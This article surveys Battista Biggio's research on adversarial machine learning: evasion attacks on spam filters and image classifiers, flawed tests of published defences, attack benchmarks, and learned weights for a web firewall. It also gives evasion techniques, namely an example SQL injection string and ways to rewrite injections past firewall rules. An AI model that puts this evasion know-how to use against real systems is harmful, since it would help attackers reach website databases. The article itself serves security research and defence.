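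Two of the group's other claims are weaker. Biggio and Roli write that the 2013 paper had the first adversarial examples on MNIST against non-linear algorithms, and the 2025 slides describe the digit classifier as a non-linear SVM. According to the paper, however, this SVM had a linear kernel. The paper's evidence that the attack works against non-linear classifiers comes from the PDF files.

They also say they were the first to discuss evasion through a surrogate. Šrndić and Laskov had already suggested it in their PDF detector paper, where they wrote that an attacker could collect similar data and train his own classifier. The evasion paper added the experiment, so Biggio's group had tested a form of transfer before Szegedy and colleagues, but only between classifiers of the same type.

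Neither group was the first to fool a trained classifier on purpose. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past a linear filter, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek followed with similar work in 2005. Dalvi's group also proposed retraining the filter on simulated attacks. Biggio and Roli consider this not very different from adversarial training, the later practice of training deep networks on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had also tried adversarial training on a small scale.

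From 2006 a group at Berkeley, including Marco Barreno and Nelson, sorted attacks on learning systems into general categories. Biggio himself dates the start of machine learning security to 2004, before he had published anything on it, and writes on one of his slides that the field "did not start in 2014".

The fullest account from outside his group is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST (2025) writes that Szegedy and Biggio "independently discovered" in 2013 how to generate adversarial examples by gradient optimisation. It credits Dalvi, Lowd and Meek with earlier examples against linear spam filters, and Szegedy with the term "adversarial examples". It also lists a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li as an early case of evasion, but that paper is about malicious errors in training data and should be classed as poisoning.

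Other researchers still name only Szegedy. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits him and his colleagues with first observing the phenomenon, which it describes as a change so small that the two images look identical. The credit is fair on that narrow definition, because the altered digits in the 2013 evasion paper were visibly different from the originals. But it can give the impression that the weakness is unique to deep networks. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers have the same problem.

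NIST's division of credit seems about right. Dalvi, Lowd and Meek showed that attackers could evade linear classifiers, and Biggio's group used gradients to extend this to non-linear ones. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to notice could fool the best image classifiers of the day, and this result drew most researchers into the field.

### The smallest change or the most confident mistake

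The two 2013 papers also asked for different things. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, now known as a minimum-distance attack:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

Biggio and colleagues used a maximum-confidence attack, in which they fixed the size of the change and looked for the input that the classifier gets wrong with the greatest confidence.

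In the toy spam filter, adding "campus" and "university" is a minimum-distance attack. It takes two changes and brings the message's score to −1. If the designer then makes the filter stricter, so that anything above −2 counts as spam, the filter catches the message. A spammer with a budget of three changes would also have misspelt "start", bringing the score to −3, and his message would still get through.

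Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A spammer doesn't care whether his changes are invisible, as long as the message arrives and people can read it. Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier against larger and larger perturbations and plotting how its accuracy falls.

They go a little too far when they say that minimum-distance attacks can provide guarantees only against an average level of change. A tester who knows the smallest successful change for every input can also count how many inputs fail at any given limit on the change. Their argument is stronger for attackers who don't know the exact model, because those attackers need a margin for error. In Szegedy's own experiments, enlarging the distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the success rate from 26.2% to 98% against the differently built network, and from 5.9% to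 43% against the network trained on the other half of the training data.

### From the 2014 framework to *Wild Patterns*

How strong an attack should be depends on what one assumes about the attacker. Biggio, Fumera and Roli set out a method for stating these assumptions in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which appeared in a journal in April 2014. The evasion paper had already used it. Much of it generalises the Berkeley categories, and it describes an attacker in three parts:

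- **Goal:** does he want to get something past the system, make it useless to legitimate users, or extract private information? Is he after particular inputs or any that will do?
- **Knowledge:** does he know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm or the trained parameters, and can he see the system's decisions?
- **Capability:** can he change training data or only new inputs, how many of them, and which features?

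The designer uses these to work out the attacker's best strategy, then simulates it and measures the damage before putting the system into use. Biggio and his co-authors call this a proactive arms race, in contrast to the usual reactive one, where the designer repairs the system only after an attack.

Besides the intrusion detector, they tested spam filters on a public collection of real emails, using 10,000 for training and the next 10,000 for testing. They compared eight linear filters, built with two learning algorithms and four vocabulary sizes. Without an attack, the filters performed about equally well. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and could add or misspell a limited number of words per message. Once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, all the spam got through. The simulation changed lists of words rather than actual emails, so it doesn't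 show whether people would still want to read the altered messages.

*Wild Patterns*, published in 2018, applied the same description to research on deep networks. In its terms, an adversarial photograph is an evasion attack by someone who can change new inputs and usually knows the whole model, and a backdoor is a poisoning attack by someone who wants to cause particular errors later. This let researchers who had used different names for similar attacks compare their assumptions. The survey's timeline of evasion attacks also links matching ideas from the two fields.

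The description also exposes assumptions that are easy to miss. Some researchers said their attacks needed no knowledge of the target. Biggio and Roli replied that anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it was trained on.

One of their examples combines both traditions. The iCub, a humanoid robot, recognises objects by passing camera images through a deep network and giving the resulting features to a simpler classifier. Biggio and his colleagues altered a picture of laundry detergent until the system classified it as a cup. They then tried a defence that rejects inputs far from the training data. It helped only against small changes, because larger ones gave the picture almost the same deep features as a picture of a real cup, though it still looked nothing like one.

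According to Biggio's slides, *Wild Patterns* won a best paper award and the *Pattern Recognition* medal in 2021. He was an associate editor of that journal at the time.

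## His assessment of twenty years of attacks and defences

On 20 October 2025, Biggio gave a keynote at RAID, a computer security conference, on Australia's Gold Coast. In his slides, he reviews the field since 2004. He writes that researchers spent two decades on "toy problems with clear mathematical formulation" and still made only slight progress, because it is difficult to test defences reliably.

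Most of these problems resemble the evasion attacks of 2013. The attacker has to fool a classifier with a change $\delta$ whose size, measured by the norm $\lVert \delta \rVert_p$, is at most $\varepsilon$. With $p = \infty$, the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. With $p = 0$, the attacker may change at most $\varepsilon$ pixels. Researchers will agree on whether such an attack has succeeded, but real attackers have no reason to respect the limit.

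Biggio considers attacks on large language models more realistic. But security is ill-defined for these models because "alignment", roughly making a model behave as its developers and users intend, has no clear definition. If a chatbot explains how a poison works, one tester may count this as a successful attack and another as a useful answer to a nurse, so the success rates they report aren't comparable. This problem seems smaller for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails. A tester can specify that an agent must not send a password to a stranger, then check whether it did.

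Biggio also thinks that securing a model in isolation is hard, and that developers should build security into their whole process. He recommends simulating foreseeable attacks in advance, as in his 2014 framework. For attacks nobody can foresee, he has no solution beyond more research on making the whole system resilient, especially when it includes agents. For instance, a system might require a person to approve every payment, which limits the damage if someone fools the model. His group has also begun to study attacks on language models.

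### How his views changed

Biggio has commented on these problems in the press since at least March 2018, when WIRED interviewed him for an article on an AI weakness that was "proving tough to fix". According to the list he keeps in *Press*, other early topics included altered stop signs and T-shirts that fool object detectors. In July 2020 he commented in WIRED on how big companies test the security of machine learning and on automating such tests in software development. His interest in the development process therefore predates the current language models.

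In 2022 Biggio spoke mostly about testing. In *Machine Learning Security*, at an ICML workshop that year, he named the lack of a systematic and scalable way to evaluate models as a main obstacle to progress. In October, in *AI Security*, he told a conference of the European standards body ETSI that AI was "extremely fragile" against adversarial examples. He proposed that developers protect and test their models and then monitor them for attacks once in use, a programme he called MLSecOps. With Luca Demetrio and Roli, he also called for tools to debug and test models before deployment, like those software engineers use for ordinary programs, in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022). But in 2023 Demontis, Pintor and colleagues wrote in *AI Security and Safety* that companies were automating model development without paying much attention to security.

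That November he gave a TEDx talk on "Intelligent Machines that Humans Can Trust", listed in his *Talks*. His *Publications* lists an October 2024 piece in *Communications of the ACM* with a more pessimistic title, "Machine Learning in Computer Security is Difficult to Fix".

His complaint about testing has hardly changed since 2022. His emphasis on language models and agents, and on making whole systems resilient when their models fail, is newer. He does not seem to have published a broader assessment in 2026, so these views date from October 2025.

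### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, a tester would prove for each input that no change within the limit can fool the model, which is called certified robustness. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, if they stay within the limit, but Biggio says such proofs are feasible only in simple cases.

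In most cases testers run attacks and count how often they fail. If an attack succeeds, the model is certainly vulnerable on that input. If it fails, there may still be a harmful change that the attack didn't find. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the two results:

$$\text{certified} \ \le\ \text{true} \ \le\ \text{measured with attacks}$$

Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly. A proof guarantees that it withstands attacks on 40 of them, and an actual attack fools it on 35 others. The model's true robustness is then between 40% and 65%, because the remaining 25 images are undecided. A developer who used a weak attack that fooled the model on only five images could report 95%.

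Many published defences later failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. These defences made the gradient useless to the attacker, so standard attacks failed even though harmful inputs still existed. Researchers then published guidelines for better tests, but the tests of 13 later defences were also flawed.

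### Repairing the tests

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021, published at NeurIPS in 2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, including Biggio, tried to detect such mistakes automatically. The paper describes six ways a gradient attack can fail, with a warning sign for each.

One of the checks is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change an image. The attacker could then replace the whole image with one from another class, so a successful attack certainly exists. If the attack still fails, the attack itself must be faulty. Another check is to look for successful images that the software discarded. Pintor and colleagues found that common attack programs in four widely used libraries returned the last image they had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

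They applied the checks to seven published defences, repaired the attacks and measured robust accuracy again:

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradient impossible to compute | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Gradient too noisy to follow | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Gradient too noisy to follow | 32% | 0% |
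| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Attack stopped too early | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Attack stopped too early or got stuck | 75% | 3% |

Two other models served as controls. An ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0%, and one trained on adversarial examples had 48%. Neither set off any warning. The 48% suggests that adversarial training provided some real robustness, though the model still failed on about half the images.

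Biggio co-wrote the 2020 paper on Deep Neural Rejection, the last defence in the table, which rejects inputs that look unlike the training data. He still presented it as a defence in his ETSI talk of October 2022. His slides cite the NeurIPS paper but don't mention this result, though he may have mentioned it aloud.

The sample doesn't show what share of all defences are bad, because the researchers chose most of these seven knowing that the original tests were wrong. Each test used only 100 inputs, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Using a stronger standard attack was not always enough. Against Turning a Weakness into a Strength, one version of a popular automated attack reduced robust accuracy to 3%, while another, which differed only in the loss it optimised, left it at 68%.

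Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer defences with reported robust accuracies between 47% and 90%. All six triggered the warning from the unlimited attack, so these figures may also be too high. But Pintor and colleagues caution that a test without any warnings may still miss a stronger attack, just as ordinary software tests can miss bugs.

### Comparing the attacks

A tester must also choose among many attacks, each of which its inventors say is better than earlier ones. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which Biggio also co-authored, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

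Each attack could query the model at most 2,000 times per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. For each image, the researchers took the smallest successful change that any attack had found, and scored every attack by how close it came to this across all images. An attack that always found the smallest change would score 100%.

Only a few attacks did consistently well, and none scored 100%, which suggests that a careful tester should combine several. Among attacks that try to change the fewest pixels, σ-zero ranked first, scoring 98.4% on small images and 99.8% on larger ones. Biggio had invented σ-zero with other members of the benchmark team. The code is public, so others can check the ranking, but independent confirmation would be useful.

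The choice of software library mattered as much as the choice of attack. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in its inventors' version and 26% in the ART library. The ART version restarts five times by default, so it uses up its 2,000 model queries early. That default suits the benchmark poorly but might matter less to someone with no query limit. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors, some of which made attacks crash. A developer who picked a weak version could easily conclude that a fragile model was safe. The benchmark covers only image classifiers, so it does not rank attacks on malware detectors or spam filters.

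### A defence that helped

The keynote also includes a more hopeful result from *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025). It concerns SQL injection, an attack on the databases behind websites. If a badly written login page inserts whatever the user types into a database command, an attacker can enter `admin' -- ` as the username. The two dashes make the database ignore the rest of the command, including the password check.

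Web firewalls try to block such requests. ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, has 62 rules for SQL injection. Each rule that matches a request adds 2 to 5 points to the request's score, and the firewall blocks the request if the score is too high. Attackers can evade the rules by rewriting the injection without changing what it does, for example by varying capital letters, inserting comments, or writing the number 1 as `0x1`.

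Floris and colleagues used a program that tries such changes at random and keeps those that lower the firewall's score. It needs no gradients. They then replaced the hand-set points with weights learned from data, and added rewritten attacks to the training set. The table gives the share of rewritten attacks that each version caught with all 62 rules available, when it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate requests:

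| Dataset | Standard firewall | Learned weights | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-A-MoLE | 39% | 58–64% | 80–85% |
| ModSec-Learn | 31% | 70–98% | 93–98% |

In his keynote Biggio summarises the gain as "from 40% to more than 90%". The gain is large on both datasets, but only one reaches 90%. His figures for unaltered attacks, from 60% to more than 95%, seem to mix the two datasets. On the dataset where the standard firewall caught about 60% of these attacks, the best new version caught 87%.

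Biggio says in the keynote that securing the model itself may help where inputs have few dimensions and the attacker is constrained. Both conditions hold for the firewall. Its model has only 62 inputs, whereas an image gives the attacker thousands of pixel values to adjust, and almost any small adjustment leaves a valid image. Each of the firewall's inputs records whether a rule matched. The attacker cannot set these inputs directly, and his injection still has to work. He cannot avoid matching some rules, and some of his tricks match rules that the original attack would not have. Adversarial training moved weight towards both kinds of rule.

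With so few inputs, the designer can also limit the damage by capping the weights. If the score is a weighted sum and an attacker can change the results of at most $\lambda$ rules, he can lower it by no more than

$$\lambda \cdot \max_j |w_j|$$

If no weight exceeds 0.5 and an attacker can change four rules, the score falls by at most 2. Biggio had studied the same idea in 2010, when he spread a spam filter's weights over many words. On the ModSec-Learn data, a model with capped weights caught 98% of rewritten attacks even without adversarial training. On the other dataset it caught only 59%, and adversarial training raised this to 82%.

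The results are limited because the researchers used the same program to create the attacks for training and testing, although it generated new attacks against each model during testing. An attacker using other methods might do better, and Floris and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks can still get through. Two of the researchers also work for Pluribus One, which sells protection for web applications.

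### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In July 2022 Biggio, Carlini, Laskov and Konrad Rieck held a seminar on machine learning security at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022) lists a paper that challenged much of the field among the seminar's impacts. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose.

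In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. The researchers examined 100 of these by hand and found that attackers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

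This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. Victims may not notice or report a sophisticated attack. The phishing sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would exclude the kind of attack Biggio recommends, which makes a classifier confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues concede at the end of their talk that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

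The objection has nevertheless lasted. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) advises testers to try simple techniques first, because real attackers are more likely to use them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to network intrusion detectors, whose gradients outsiders cannot see. An attacker can sometimes get around this by training a surrogate model, as the 2013 evasion paper showed, but the surrogate in that paper learned from the real classifier's decisions, which an intruder may not be able to observe.

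Biggio had helped to collect evidence on the question through a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning in companies (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*). Some reported evasion or poisoning attacks, but the respondents were more worried about ordinary security problems such as stolen access. Kathrin Grosse wrote in a summary of her Dagstuhl talk, which Biggio, Carlini and colleagues published in *Security of Machine Learning*, that neither attack seemed frequent "(yet)". The survey can't give a reliable rate, because the researchers recruited many respondents through personal contacts and online groups, and some respondents confused attacks with accidental failures.

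Gradient attacks are still useful for testing despite this objection, because a designer wants to know the worst that could happen and gradients are an efficient way to look for it. But the objection is a reason not to spend most of a security budget on them, and it supports Biggio's view that protecting the model alone is not enough. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past them all. Grosse later made a similar point with other co-authors, including Bieringer, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which notes that researchers often study models in isolation although companies use them as parts of larger systems.

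### Tests for the EU AI Act

Reliable tests now matter for legal reasons too. The EU AI Act requires conformity assessments for AI systems, and Demontis and colleagues count robustness against attackers among its main requirements for high-risk uses. AI Week's *Bridging the Gap between AI Security Science and AI Compliance* (2026) announced a session on 19 May about InfoAIcert, a project to turn sAIfer Lab's research into compliance tools. The announcement lists the University of Genoa and Tinexta Infocert, a digital identity company, but does not name Biggio.

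It also concedes that the scientific foundations for such assessments "are still emerging". If an assessor relies on simulated attacks, a certificate of compliance will show only that those attacks failed.
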